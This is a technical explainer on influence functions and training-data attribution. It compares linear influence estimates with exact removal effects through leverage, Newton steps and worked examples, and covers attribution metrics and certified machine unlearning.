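# Infinitesimal upweighting versus finite removal of training examples

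## Lowering an example's weight and deleting it

An influence function measures how a trained model responds when one training example counts slightly less or more. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual observations can move a result. Machine-learning researchers use it to estimate how a model would differ if an example had been missing from its training data. Deleting the example and retraining would show this directly, but requires a training run for every example of interest. The influence function needs only the model already trained. It gives the rate at which that model changes as the example's weight begins to fall, and the estimate extends this rate in a straight line to zero weight. The rate is a derivative, which describes an infinitesimal change, so the estimate can be inaccurate for a finite change such as deletion.

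Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s. Jaeckel described it in 1972 as the infinitesimal jackknife (the ordinary jackknife recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn). Hampel introduced the influence curve in 1974, and in 1977 Cook studied how single observations affect a linear regression. Later work used very small datasets, such as the 24 observations in a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg. The method reached modern machine learning mainly through *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017).

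### The weight path and its slope

Most supervised models come from empirical risk minimization. A loss L(z, θ) scores how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z, and training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss over the n training examples. To study deletion, give every example a weight:

J(θ) = (1/n) [ w₁L(z₁, θ) + w₂L(z₂, θ) + … + wₙL(zₙ, θ) ]

Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Setting one weight to 0 removes that example, so minimizing J again retrains the model without it. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) treats the fitted parameters as a function of the whole list of weights, so leaving out k examples means setting k of the weights to 0.

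θ(w) denotes the parameters fitted when a single example z has weight w and all the others have weight 1. As w goes from 1 to 0, θ(w) traces the weight path from the trained model θ(1) to the retrained model θ(0). The gradient ∇L(z, θ) and the Hessian H(w) describe this path locally. The gradient lists how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of J and describes how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum.

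At a minimum the weighted gradients cancel, so at every point of the path

(1/n) [ sum of ∇L(zᵢ, θ(w)) over the other examples + w∇L(z, θ(w)) ] = 0.

This holds for every w, so the left side does not change as w changes, and its derivative with respect to w is zero as well. The derivative has two parts. Changing w directly, with θ held still, contributes (1/n)∇L(z, θ(w)). Changing w also moves the parameters, at the rate θ′(w), and that movement contributes H(w)θ′(w). The two parts must sum to zero, which gives

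θ′(w) = −(1/n) H(w)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(w)).

The influence function is this slope at full weight, θ′(1). Its sign makes sense because extra weight on z moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss. They move further where the training loss is flat.

The derivation requires an invertible Hessian, and the end of the path is certain to be the retrained model only if the training objective has a single minimum at each value of the example's weight. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) assumes strong convexity, which guarantees both, but neural network objectives usually aren't strongly convex.

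### Deletion as a finite step

Deletion changes w by −1, so the linear estimate of the parameter change is

θ(0) − θ(1) ≈ −θ′(1) = (1/n) H(1)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(1)).

The exact change is minus the average of θ′(w) over all weights between 0 and 1. The estimate replaces that average with the slope at one end, so it is accurate to the extent that the slope stays constant over that range.

Four numbers are enough to show the difference. Fitting one value θ to 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing the sum of half the squared distances gives their mean, 4. With weight w on the 10, the fitted value is θ(w) = (6 + 10w)/(3 + w), and its slope is 24/(3 + w)². At full weight the slope is 1.5, so the influence estimate of deleting the 10 is a fall of 1.5. The true fall is 2, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The slope rises from 1.5 to about 2.67 as w falls from 1 to 0 because the 10 helps hold θ in place, and this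 effect weakens as its weight falls.

Koh and Liang write the same step differently. They add a term εL(z, θ) to the average loss, so the example's weight is 1 + nε and deletion is ε = −1/n. That value is small when n is large, but it always removes the example's entire weight. The error enters in the last simplification of their derivation. Until then, their formula inverts the curvature of the full loss plus ε times the curvature of the example's loss. They drop the second term because ε is small. Keeping that term with ε = −1/n would give the Newton step, which uses the curvature of the retained data.

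Neglecting this is often harmless when n is large. Giordano and colleagues prove that, for smooth problems whose Hessian stays well away from singular, the error in the approximated parameters after removing a fixed number of examples shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. If no single example's gradient grows with the dataset, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² while the change being estimated shrinks like 1/n, so the relative error goes to zero.

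### From parameters to a target function

People rarely want the parameters themselves. They want a target function f(θ), such as the loss on one test example. Its removal effect is f(θ(0)) − f(θ(1)), the value after removal minus the value before, so a positive removal effect on a test loss means that the example was helping. The usual estimate multiplies the estimated parameter change by the gradient of f:

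removal effect ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ(1))ᵀ H(1)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(1)).

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two linear approximations in this formula. One replaces the weight path with a straight line, and the other does the same to the target function. A prediction that is linear in the parameters has only the path error, whereas a test loss normally has both errors.

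The errors can also cancel. In the four-number example, suppose the target is half the squared distance from θ to a test value of 1. Deleting the 10 lowers this loss from 4.5 to 0.5, a removal effect of −4. The full linear estimate is close, at 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. Correcting only the path, by using θ's true fall of 2, worsens the estimate to −6. Correcting only the target, by evaluating the loss at the estimated θ of 2.5, gives −3.375, which is also less accurate than the full linear estimate. A good match on a test loss is therefore weak evidence that the estimated parameters are right.

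Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight, and multiply by −1/n to predict the effect of a deletion. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines influence as the deletion estimate itself, which flips the sign. Bae and colleagues use a positive ε for weight removed. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for logistic regression that estimates the output with the example minus the output without it, the reverse of the order used above.

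### What else changes when n shrinks

After an example is deleted, retraining code that averages the loss divides by n − 1 instead of n. This does not affect the result if the loss is the only term in the objective, because rescaling a function does not move its minimum. It does matter if the objective includes a regularizer, a penalty on large parameters such as (λ/2)‖θ‖², because rescaling only the loss changes its weight relative to the penalty.

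Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, so deleting an example also removes its share of the penalty. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, get the same result by adding a penalty of (λn/2)‖θ‖² to the summed loss, which adds a term λθ to the removed example's gradient. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, instead keep a fixed penalty outside the sum. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) also uses a summed loss and a fixed regularizer, and it varies the amount of weight removed from 0 to 1.

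Add a penalty of ½θ² to the summed loss of the four numbers and the fit drops from 4 to 3.2. Deleting the 10 takes it to 1.5 if the penalty stays whole, and to 1.6 if a quarter of the penalty leaves with the example:

| Penalty after deletion | Influence estimate | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −1.36 | −1.7 |
| Reduced by a quarter | −1.2 | −1.6 |

Taking the estimate from one row and the retraining from the other adds a discrepancy unrelated to linearization. This discrepancy is negligible for one example among thousands but not for a quarter of the data, because a fixed penalty then has a third more weight relative to the average loss than before.

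Even without a regularizer, the choice of path affects the estimate. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes a path on which the retained examples gain weight as the removed ones lose it, so that the total weight stays at n. This path starts and ends at the same two models as the ordinary path, but when m examples are removed, its initial slope is steeper by a factor of n/(n − m). For the four numbers, that factor is 4/3, which turns the estimate of −1.5 into the exact −2. This exact match is special to a plain mean, where each number supplies exactly 1/n of the curvature. In more complex models, an example's leverage (its share of the curvature in its own direction) is usually larger and varies between examples.

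### Judging agreement with retraining

In 2017, Koh and Liang compared predicted changes in loss with the actual changes after deleting examples and retraining. They used a logistic regression that sorts MNIST images of handwritten digits into ten classes, with 55,000 training images, 7,840 parameters and an L2 penalty of 0.01. For one misclassified test image, they found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. The setting was nearly ideal for linear extrapolation because the objective was strictly convex and each example carried only 1/55,000 of the total weight.

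Their other checks used less favorable models. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose hinge loss is made of two straight pieces, the estimates were far too large because the hinge has no curvature, so they did not account for how close an example lay to its corner. Computing influence on a smoothed hinge brought the Pearson correlation with retraining to 0.95. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, retraining continued from the trained parameters, and the correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.86.

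A correlation of 0.86 is compatible with predictions that are all half the true size, or all double it. Pearson correlation does not change when every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number. Spearman correlation compares only the ranks, and, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. R squared does register size. It is 1 minus the mean squared error of the predictions divided by the variance of the actual changes. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, split it into three parts:

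R² = 2ρα − α² − β²

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, α is the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the actual changes, and β is the difference between their means in units of the actual spread. They apply the formula to changes in training labels, but the algebra also holds for deletions. When ρ = 1 and β = 0, predictions score 0.75 if they have half the actual spread, 0.19 if they have a tenth of it, and 0 if they have double.

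Koh, Ang and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They trained regularized logistic regressions on five datasets and, for each, built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, most of them chosen to have similar members. Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects ran from 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often far off and mostly too small. The ranking stays accurate when all the estimates are too small by a similar factor, but not when that factor varies enough from group to group, and Koh, Ang and colleagues construct cases where the pattern fails. The order is enough for choosing which examples to inspect by hand, but not for determining whether a decision would flip without certain records, which depends on the size of the effect.

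The most common measure today is also a rank correlation. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which works in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs, and average it over test examples.

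If the subsets hold half the data, each retraining deletes the other half, so the LDS tests a change far larger than a single deletion. Because it sums the scores of individual examples, it also tests whether their effects are additive. One predictor in *Tensor Network Datamodels* reached a rank correlation of 0.738 when its own predictions for whole subsets were used instead of summed scores, but its LDS on the same subsets was only 0.386.

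Noise in retraining can also cause a low LDS. Networks trained twice on the same subset give different outputs, which pulls the score towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that, with Pearson instead of Spearman correlation, the score shrinks by a factor of √(1 + s/R), where s is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the signal and R is the number of retrainings averaged per subset. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they estimate a median s of 3.43, so even a perfect predictor would score about 0.77 with five retrainings per subset and 0.48 with one. For a language model on the question-answering dataset QNLI, where s is 0.19, a perfect predictor would score 0.98 with five retrainings. Two retrainings per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it, but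 the corrected score is still a correlation, so it doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size.

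## Removing one point from a linear regression

Least-squares regression has an exact formula for the fitted coefficients as a training point's weight goes from full to zero, so we can compare the influence estimate with the actual effect of removal without retraining. The two differ only by a factor that depends on the removed point's leverage.

### The exact formula

Each training example has a vector x of d input values and a label y. The model predicts xᵀθ, and its loss on the example is ½(y − xᵀθ)². Let A be the sum of xxᵀ over all n examples, which is n times the Hessian H(1). For the point whose weight will change, let e = y − xᵀθ(1) be the residual, the amount by which the label exceeds the prediction. The gradient of its loss is −ex, so the influence estimate of deleting it is

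Δ = −eA⁻¹x.

Lowering the point's weight by t, from 1 to 1 − t, reduces the total curvature from A to A − txxᵀ. It also upsets the balance of gradients at θ(1). All n gradients sum to zero there, so taking away a fraction t of one of them leaves tex. The parameters have to move until the gradients cancel again:

(A − txxᵀ)[θ(1 − t) − θ(1)] = −tex.

Solving for the movement means inverting A − txxᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison identity expresses this inverse through A⁻¹:

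(A − txxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + tA⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹/(1 − th), where h = xᵀA⁻¹x.

Multiplying the right side by x gives A⁻¹x[1 + th/(1 − th)], which simplifies to A⁻¹x/(1 − th). The movement is therefore

θ(1 − t) − θ(1) = Δ · t/(1 − th),

and deleting the point completely, with t = 1, gives

θ(0) − θ(1) = Δ/(1 − h).

The deletion formula is exact because a squared loss has the same curvature at every θ, which also makes the Newton step exact for this model. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) credits the formula to Beckman and Trussell (1974) and Cook (1977). Statisticians used deletion diagnostics to look for outliers, and in 1982 Cook and Weisberg published a book on the subject, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

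### What leverage measures

The number h is the point's leverage. Deletion moves the parameters in the direction A⁻¹x. Along that direction, the point supplies a fraction h of the total curvature and the other points supply the remaining 1 − h. The influence estimate divides the point's gradient by the total curvature, but deletion leaves only 1 − h of it, so the actual change in the parameters is 1/(1 − h) times the estimate.

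Leverage h lies between 0 and 1. At h = 1, the point is the only one that constrains the fit in some direction, so deleting it leaves infinitely many equally good solutions and the formula divides by zero.

Leverage is also the amount by which the prediction at x rises when the point's own label rises by 1. A high-leverage point therefore pulls the fit towards its own label, which shrinks its residual e. If the model is refitted without the point, the residual there is e/(1 − h), and the removal effect is −A⁻¹x times this held-out residual. The influence estimate is −A⁻¹x times e, so it underestimates the size of the effect.

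Leverage depends only on the inputs. A point far from the others can have a leverage of 0.9, yet deleting it does not change the fitted coefficients if its label equals the prediction of a regression fitted to the other points.

### Five points on a line

A line through the origin has one parameter, its slope. For the data x = 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 and y = 1, 1, 1, 3, 7, the sum of x² is 20 and the sum of xy is 34, so the fitted slope is 34/20 = 1.7. The leverage of each point is x²/20.

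| Point | Residual | Leverage | Influence estimate | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three (1, 1) | −0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Fourth (1, 3) | 1.3 | 0.05 | −0.065 | −0.068 |
| Fifth (4, 7) | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.2 |

Refitting without the fifth point confirms the last row. The slope is then the mean of 1, 1, 1 and 3, which is 1.5. The prediction at x = 4 drops from 6.8 to 6, and the residual there grows from 0.2 to 1.

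Deleting the fifth point changes the slope almost three times as much as deleting the fourth, but the influence estimates rank the fourth point highest and the fifth about level with the first three. The estimates do rank the first four points correctly relative to each other, and those points all have the same leverage. Hu and colleagues prove that influence estimates can also pick the wrong top point in linear regressions with more parameters.

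Most of the fifth point's effect on the slope comes late as its weight is reduced to zero. Halving the weight changes the slope by only −0.033, a sixth of the full change. At half weight the point still contributes 8 of the remaining 12 units of curvature, so it still largely determines the slope. The slope reaches half its full change, −0.1, only when the weight is down to a sixth, and removing the last tenth of the weight changes it by −0.071. The rate of change grows as 1/(1 − th)² and is 25 times as high at the end as at the start.

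Adding higher derivatives at full weight improves the influence estimate only slowly for a high-leverage point. The factor 1/(1 − h) is the sum of the series 1 + h + h² + …, and the influence estimate keeps only the first term. That term gives 95% of the removal effect for the fourth point but 20% for the fifth. For the fifth point, a second term raises this to 36%, and it takes eleven terms to pass 90%.

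### Average leverage is d/n

The leverages of all n points add up to d, the number of parameters. Each leverage is xᵀA⁻¹x, and summing these over the data gives the trace of A⁻¹A, which is the d × d identity matrix. The average leverage is therefore d/n, or 1/5 in the five-point example.

The influence estimate equals (1 − h) times the removal effect, so it falls short by a share h, which averages d/n. With 100 examples per parameter, the average shortfall is 1%. With two examples per parameter, it is half, and collecting more data does not help if the model grows in proportion. When d = n and A is still invertible, the fit passes through every point, so all the residuals and influence estimates are zero, although every point has a leverage of 1.

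A point can have high leverage even when the average leverage is small. If there were 1,600 points at x = 1 instead of four, the leverage of the point at x = 4 would fall from 0.8 to about 0.01, because the other points would contribute nearly all of the curvature. But some points keep their leverage however large the dataset becomes. For example, if the inputs are word counts and a word occurs in only one document, that document alone determines the word's coefficient and has a leverage of 1, even in a dataset with a million other documents.

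### How ridge regularization lowers leverage

Ridge regression adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the summed loss, and with it a curvature of λ in every direction. If the penalty stays whole after the deletion, the derivation above still holds with A + λI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix. Leverage becomes

h = xᵀ(A + λI)⁻¹x,

which falls as λ rises because the penalty now supplies part of the curvature, and deletion does not remove that part. A direction in which the data have curvature s adds s/(s + λ) to the sum of the leverages, where it used to add 1. Directions with s far above λ still count almost fully, while those with s far below it hardly count. Statisticians call this sum the effective degrees of freedom. It can be far smaller than n even in a model with more parameters than examples.

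In the five-point example, setting λ = 20 doubles the curvature, which halves the slope and every leverage. The fifth point then has a leverage of 0.4, an influence estimate of −0.36 and a removal effect of −0.6. The fourth has an estimate of −0.054 and an effect of −0.055, so the estimates rank the points correctly. The fifth point's removal effect has tripled because the penalty pulls the line away from it, raising its residual from 0.2 to 3.6. The penalty makes the estimate more accurate for the penalized model, but that model's removal effects can differ greatly from those of the unpenalized model.

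### When parameters are as numerous as examples

Cui (2026) explains in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* that in the classical limit, where n grows and d stays fixed, a point's influence depends only on the point itself. When n and d grow together, it also depends on all the other training examples. Cui works out the distribution of exact deletion effects across a dataset with Gaussian inputs. For squared loss with noisy labels, the squared distance the parameters move follows a scaled chi-squared distribution (that of a squared normal variable), with a scale proportional to the model's test error. This result rests partly on a conjecture, but it agrees with the residual form of the deletion formula. With many Gaussian inputs, A⁻¹x has nearly the same length for every point, so the held-out residual determines how far each deletion moves the fit.

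Statisticians wanted accurate deletion effects in this regime so they could approximate leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on new data by predicting each example from a fit to all the others. Computing it exactly takes n fits. Using five large folds takes only five, but removing a fifth of the data can change a high-dimensional fit so much that the error estimate becomes badly biased. *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error* (Rahnama Rad and Maleki, 2018) replaces the n fits with one fit and a correction for each example.

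Their method covers generalized linear models such as logistic and Poisson regression, in which the loss depends on the parameters only through xᵀθ. Let ℓ′ and ℓ″ be the first and second derivatives of an example's loss with respect to xᵀθ. The example's curvature is ℓ″xxᵀ, which has the same form as in least squares apart from the multiplier. One Newton step on the retained data, starting from the full fit, therefore leads through the same matrix identity to

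held-out prediction ≈ xᵀθ(1) + (ℓ′/ℓ″) · h/(1 − h).

Here h = ℓ″xᵀJ⁻¹x, and J is the curvature of the summed loss plus that of the penalty. For squared loss, ℓ″ = 1 and ℓ′ = −e, and the result is exact. For the fifth point on the line, it gives 6.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 6.

For other losses, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the step leaves an error. Rahnama Rad and Maleki bound this error for Gaussian inputs and a fixed ratio of n to d, assuming a smooth loss and penalty and a total curvature that stays above some positive constant. With high probability, the largest error among the n held-out predictions shrinks like 1/√n, up to powers of log n. The corrections need not shrink, because leverage does not shrink when the ratio of n to d is fixed. If d is fixed, the difference between the approximate and exact cross-validation scores shrinks faster than 1/n.

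The method also handles the lasso, which penalizes the sum of absolute coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Only inputs with nonzero coefficients enter h, so the leverages add up to the number of those coefficients. Rahnama Rad and Maleki tested the approximation on a lasso Poisson regression with 3,133 observations and 10,000 parameters, fitted to recordings from grid cells (neurons that respond to an animal's position) in a rat's brain. The approximation took 7 seconds, while exact leave-one-out took 60,428 seconds (almost 17 hours). The two error curves were close even though the inputs were mostly zeros and far from Gaussian. In other tests, the approximation got worse at extremely small λ, especially with more parameters than examples.

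Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, apply the same correction to data attribution, where the target function is usually the loss on a new test example. They prove, under similar assumptions, that

influence estimate = (1 − h) × removal effect + a smaller error.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the removal effect is at most of order 1/√n and the remaining error is of order 1/n. The relative error of the influence estimate therefore settles near h as the data and the model grow together. The Newfluence estimator computes the parameters after the Newton step, θ(1) + Δ/(1 − h), and evaluates the test loss there. This corrects the path and avoids a linear approximation of the target. Newfluence's error is of order 1/n.

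Zou and colleagues checked this on simulated logistic regressions with a ridge penalty, using 250 to 1,000 training examples and twice as many parameters as examples. They deleted each training example in turn and ranked the examples by their effect on the loss at each of 100 test points. They compared these rankings with the estimated ones using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they agree on none.

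| Ridge penalty λ | Average leverage | τ, influence function | τ, Newfluence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 10 | about 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an average leverage of 0.69, the influence estimates recover, on average, only about 31% of each removal effect. But they order about 94% of the pairs correctly, as the τ of 0.88 shows. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) also found on real data that the ordinary and corrected estimates agree when examples far outnumber parameters or the penalty is strong.

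The ranking at λ = 0.01 is probably good largely because the inputs are Gaussian. Bellec (2026), in *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II*, extends the guarantee for held-out predictions to every finite-valued, strongly convex penalty, smooth or not, with a proof in the proof checker Lean. The average squared error is at most of order 1/n when the loss has bounded first and second derivatives, as the logistic loss does. Bellec also proves that, with Gaussian inputs, a single number γ can replace xᵀJ⁻¹x/(1 − h) for every example with the same order of accuracy.

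If that replacement is accurate, 1/(1 − h) is close to 1 + ℓ″γ, so the correction differs between examples only through ℓ″. In logistic regression, ℓ″ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1. The influence function therefore understates the effect of removing an example most when p is near 0.5, which changes the ranking somewhat. Real datasets can contain points like the one at x = 4, whose inputs alone give them much higher leverage than the rest, and the ranking can then be much worse than the simulations suggest.

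## When removal changes the curvature of the loss

The exact correction for least squares, dividing by 1 − h, relies on constant curvature, which most other losses lack. With these losses, the Hessian changes for two reasons as an example's weight falls from 1 to 0. The example's own curvature drops out of the sum, and the parameters move to a point where the remaining examples have different curvature. The influence estimate leaves out both changes, while the Newton step includes the first.

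### The Newton step

Newton's method minimizes a function by fitting a quadratic with the same gradient and Hessian as the function at the current point, moving to the minimum of that quadratic, and repeating from there. Each step is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient.

To estimate a removal effect, take one such jump on the loss of the retained examples, starting from the trained parameters θ(1). The gradients of all n examples cancel at θ(1), so the retained examples' gradients sum to −∇L(z, θ(1)). The jump is therefore

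Newton step = (1/n) [H(1) − (1/n)∇²L(z, θ(1))]⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(1)),

which differs from

influence estimate = (1/n) H(1)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(1))

only in the Hessian that it inverts. The influence estimate inverts the Hessian of the full data, and the Newton step inverts that of the retained data. *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) gives the same pair of formulas for leave-one-out cross-validation. To remove a group, replace the gradient in both formulas with the sum of the members' gradients, and subtract every member's curvature in the Newton step.

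Using a Newton step to estimate the effect of deleting an observation goes back to Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981). Pregibon wanted to detect outlying labels and extreme inputs that distort a logistic regression, and built the diagnostics from quantities that the fitting program already produces, so they require almost no extra computation. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, Pregibon found a single Newton step remarkably accurate for deleting one observation. Koh and colleagues point out that Pregibon also noted that influence estimates tend to be too small.

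The Newton step is more accurate, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for each group removed, while every influence estimate uses the same one. Also, unlike influence estimates, the Newton step's estimates for single examples don't add up to its estimate for the group.

If the loss is quadratic, the Newton step's quadratic approximation is exact, so a single step gives the retrained parameters. Otherwise, the step's error comes entirely from changes in the curvature between θ(1) and the retrained parameters.

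### Ten yes-or-no outcomes

A logistic regression with only an intercept shows both sources of error. Its one parameter θ is the log-odds of a positive outcome, and the model gives every example the same probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) of being positive. The gradient of the loss is p − 1 for a positive example and p for a negative one. The curvature is p(1 − p) for both.

Suppose 2 of 10 outcomes are positive. The fit is p = 0.2, or θ = −1.386, and each example has a curvature of 0.16. Removing one positive leaves 1 in 9, which has log-odds of −2.079, so the removal effect is −0.693. The influence estimate divides the gradient of −0.8 by the total curvature of 1.6, and the Newton step divides it by the 1.44 that remains:

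| Removed | Influence estimate | Newton step | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One negative | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| One positive | −0.5 | −0.556 | −0.693 |
| Both positives | −1 | −1.25 | No finite value |

When one positive is removed, the Newton step corrects less than a third of the influence estimate's error. The rest arises because the log-odds move further from zero, into a region where the logistic loss has less curvature. Each retained example's curvature falls from 0.16 to 0.099 on the way to the new fit, so the parameter moves further than it would if the curvature were fixed. Removing a negative instead moves the log-odds towards zero, so the curvature rises and the Newton step overshoots slightly.

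With weight w on one positive example, the log-odds are log((1 + w)/8), and their slope with respect to w is 1/(1 + w). The slope doubles from 0.5 at full weight (w = 1) to 1 at zero weight (w = 0) and averages 0.693 over that range.

If both positives have weight w, the log-odds are log(w/4), which falls without bound as w approaches 0. At a weight of 0.1 the log-odds have fallen by 2.3, and at 0.01 by 4.6. With only negatives left, any decrease in θ lowers the loss, so no finite minimizer exists. Neither the influence estimate of −1 nor the Newton step of −1.25 indicates this. Adding a weak penalty of 0.005θ² to the summed loss makes the removal effect finite, at −3.68, but the Newton step is still only −1.23.

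Changes in the predicted probability behave differently. After one positive is removed, the true probability is 1/9, or 0.111. There are two ways to predict this value from an estimated shift in θ. One is to multiply the shift by the slope of the probability, 0.16, and add the result to the original probability. The other is to evaluate the logistic function at the shifted log-odds.

| Estimated shift in θ | Linear prediction | Logistic function at shifted θ |
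|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate, −0.5 | 0.120 | 0.132 |
| Newton step, −0.556 | 0.111 | 0.125 |

The fully linear estimate of 0.12 is closer to the truth than 0.132, although 0.132 uses the exact logistic function. The influence estimate understates the fall in θ, but the linear approximation overstates how much the probability falls for a given fall in θ, so the two errors partly cancel. With the Newton step they cancel exactly, and the linear prediction equals the mean of the remaining labels, which is the refitted probability. It also gives the correct probability of 0 when both positives are removed, even though the true log-odds are then minus infinity and the estimated log-odds are finite. This exact match is specific to a model that gives every example the same probability.

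### Taking more than one step

Repeating the Newton step on the retained data updates the curvature at each new estimate. With one positive example removed, the estimated change in log-odds is −0.556 after one step, −0.686 after two and −0.693 after three. If both positives are removed, the steps never converge, because each one lowers the log-odds by more than 1.

The number of Newton steps matters in machine unlearning, which updates a model as if certain people's data had never been used to train it. Many unlearning methods take one or more of these steps and then add random noise to hide the remaining error. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models whose number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. When the number of deletions stays bounded, two steps give a reliable result but one does not. More deletions can require more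 steps, and the analysis covers cases where the number of deletions grows more slowly than the cube root of n.

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, prove that one step is enough for the same kind of model with well-calibrated Gaussian noise. They use a different definition of successful unlearning and attribute the difference in step count to the earlier definition, which fits poorly with added noise. The disagreement is therefore about how much error the noise can hide, not about how accurate the step is.

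Errors can also build up when deletion requests arrive one after another. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that one, two or three Newton iterations per deletion are enough with high probability, depending on which of four unlearning guarantees the model must meet. For the guarantees that require two or three iterations, fewer can fail once the deletions add up to a fixed fraction of the data.

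### Bounds that need curvature everywhere

The usual bound on the Newton step's error starts from the gradient of the retained loss at the end of the step. This gradient would be zero if the Hessian were constant. If the Hessian changes with the parameters at a rate of at most M, the gradient is at most M/2 times the squared length of the step.

To turn this gradient into a distance from the retrained parameters, the proof assumes global strong convexity: at every possible θ, the retained loss has a curvature of at least μ > 0 in every direction. The distance is then at most the leftover gradient divided by μ. The step itself is no longer than the removed examples' total gradient divided by μ, and for k examples that total is at most kG, where G is the length of the largest single gradient. Together these give

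error of the Newton step ≤ M k² G² / (2μ³).

The inverse curvature is cubed because the proof divides by μ once to convert the gradient into a distance and twice more by squaring the step length, which contains a factor of 1/μ.

Without a penalty, logistic regression has no positive minimum curvature μ, because the curvature p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. Only a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² can guarantee a positive minimum, and then μ = λ. In the ten-outcome example with λ = 0.01, the bound on the error in the estimated effect of removing one positive outcome is about 276,000, while the actual error is 0.13.

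Penalties this weak are normal in practice. For logistic regressions on six datasets, Koh and colleagues used cross-validation to choose penalties between 0.0001 and 0.022 per training example. The cube of the inverse penalty is between about 10⁵ and 10¹². They proved a bound of this kind for groups, but found that the Newton step's error was very small on most of their datasets.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that the penalty per example that gives the best predictions typically shrinks like d/n, where d is the number of parameters. For well-behaved logistic regressions, the bound then scales like k²n/d², so it grows with the dataset even though the true error shrinks. This also affects unlearning, because the amount of noise a method must add depends on the best available error bound.

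Some earlier proofs need strong convexity only near the retrained parameters or along the path to them. But without retraining, nobody knows where those parameters are or how flat the loss is there.

### Conditions near the Newton step

Rubinstein and Hopkins replace the global assumption with conditions around the end of the Newton step, a point that is available without retraining. Their theorem has three conditions:

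1. Within a distance r of the end of the step, the retained loss has a curvature of at least c in every direction.
2. Between θ(1) and the end of the step, the Hessian of the retained loss changes little in the direction of the step. Multiplying the change by the step gives a vector of length at most b.
3. The ratio b/c is less than r.

The retained loss then has a local minimum within b/c of the end of the step. If the loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model. A larger r makes the third condition easier to satisfy, but the curvature must then stay above c over a larger region, which can require a smaller c.

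The proof has two parts. The first bounds the gradient at the end of the Newton step. This gradient would be zero if the Hessian were constant, so it equals the change in the Hessian, averaged along the step and multiplied by the step. By the second condition, the gradient's length is at most b.

The second step is to move outward from the center in any direction. At the start, the loss can fall at a rate of at most b. Curvature raises the slope by at least c per unit of distance, so the loss must be rising beyond a distance of b/c. The lowest point in the region therefore lies within b/c of the center. Since b/c is less than r, this point is in the region's interior, so it is a local minimum.

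All three conditions hold in the ten-outcome example, without a penalty, when one positive is removed. The curvature of the retained loss falls from 1.44 to 0.99 over a step of length 0.556, so b is 0.25. Within r = 0.35 of the end of the step, the curvature never drops below c = 0.75. The ratio b/c is then 0.335, just under r. The actual error of 0.138 is a little over a third of this bound. When both positives are removed, no r can satisfy the conditions, because the theorem would then guarantee a minimum that does not exist.

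Rubinstein and Hopkins also measure changes in the Hessian more leniently than the older proofs. Their second condition concerns only the direction of the step, whereas the older proofs limit the change in every direction at once, which is a demanding requirement when there are many parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem does not cover penalties with corners, such as the lasso's. For a nonconvex loss, it guarantees a local minimum near the Newton step, but training might end up in a different one.

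### How the errors grow with n, d and k

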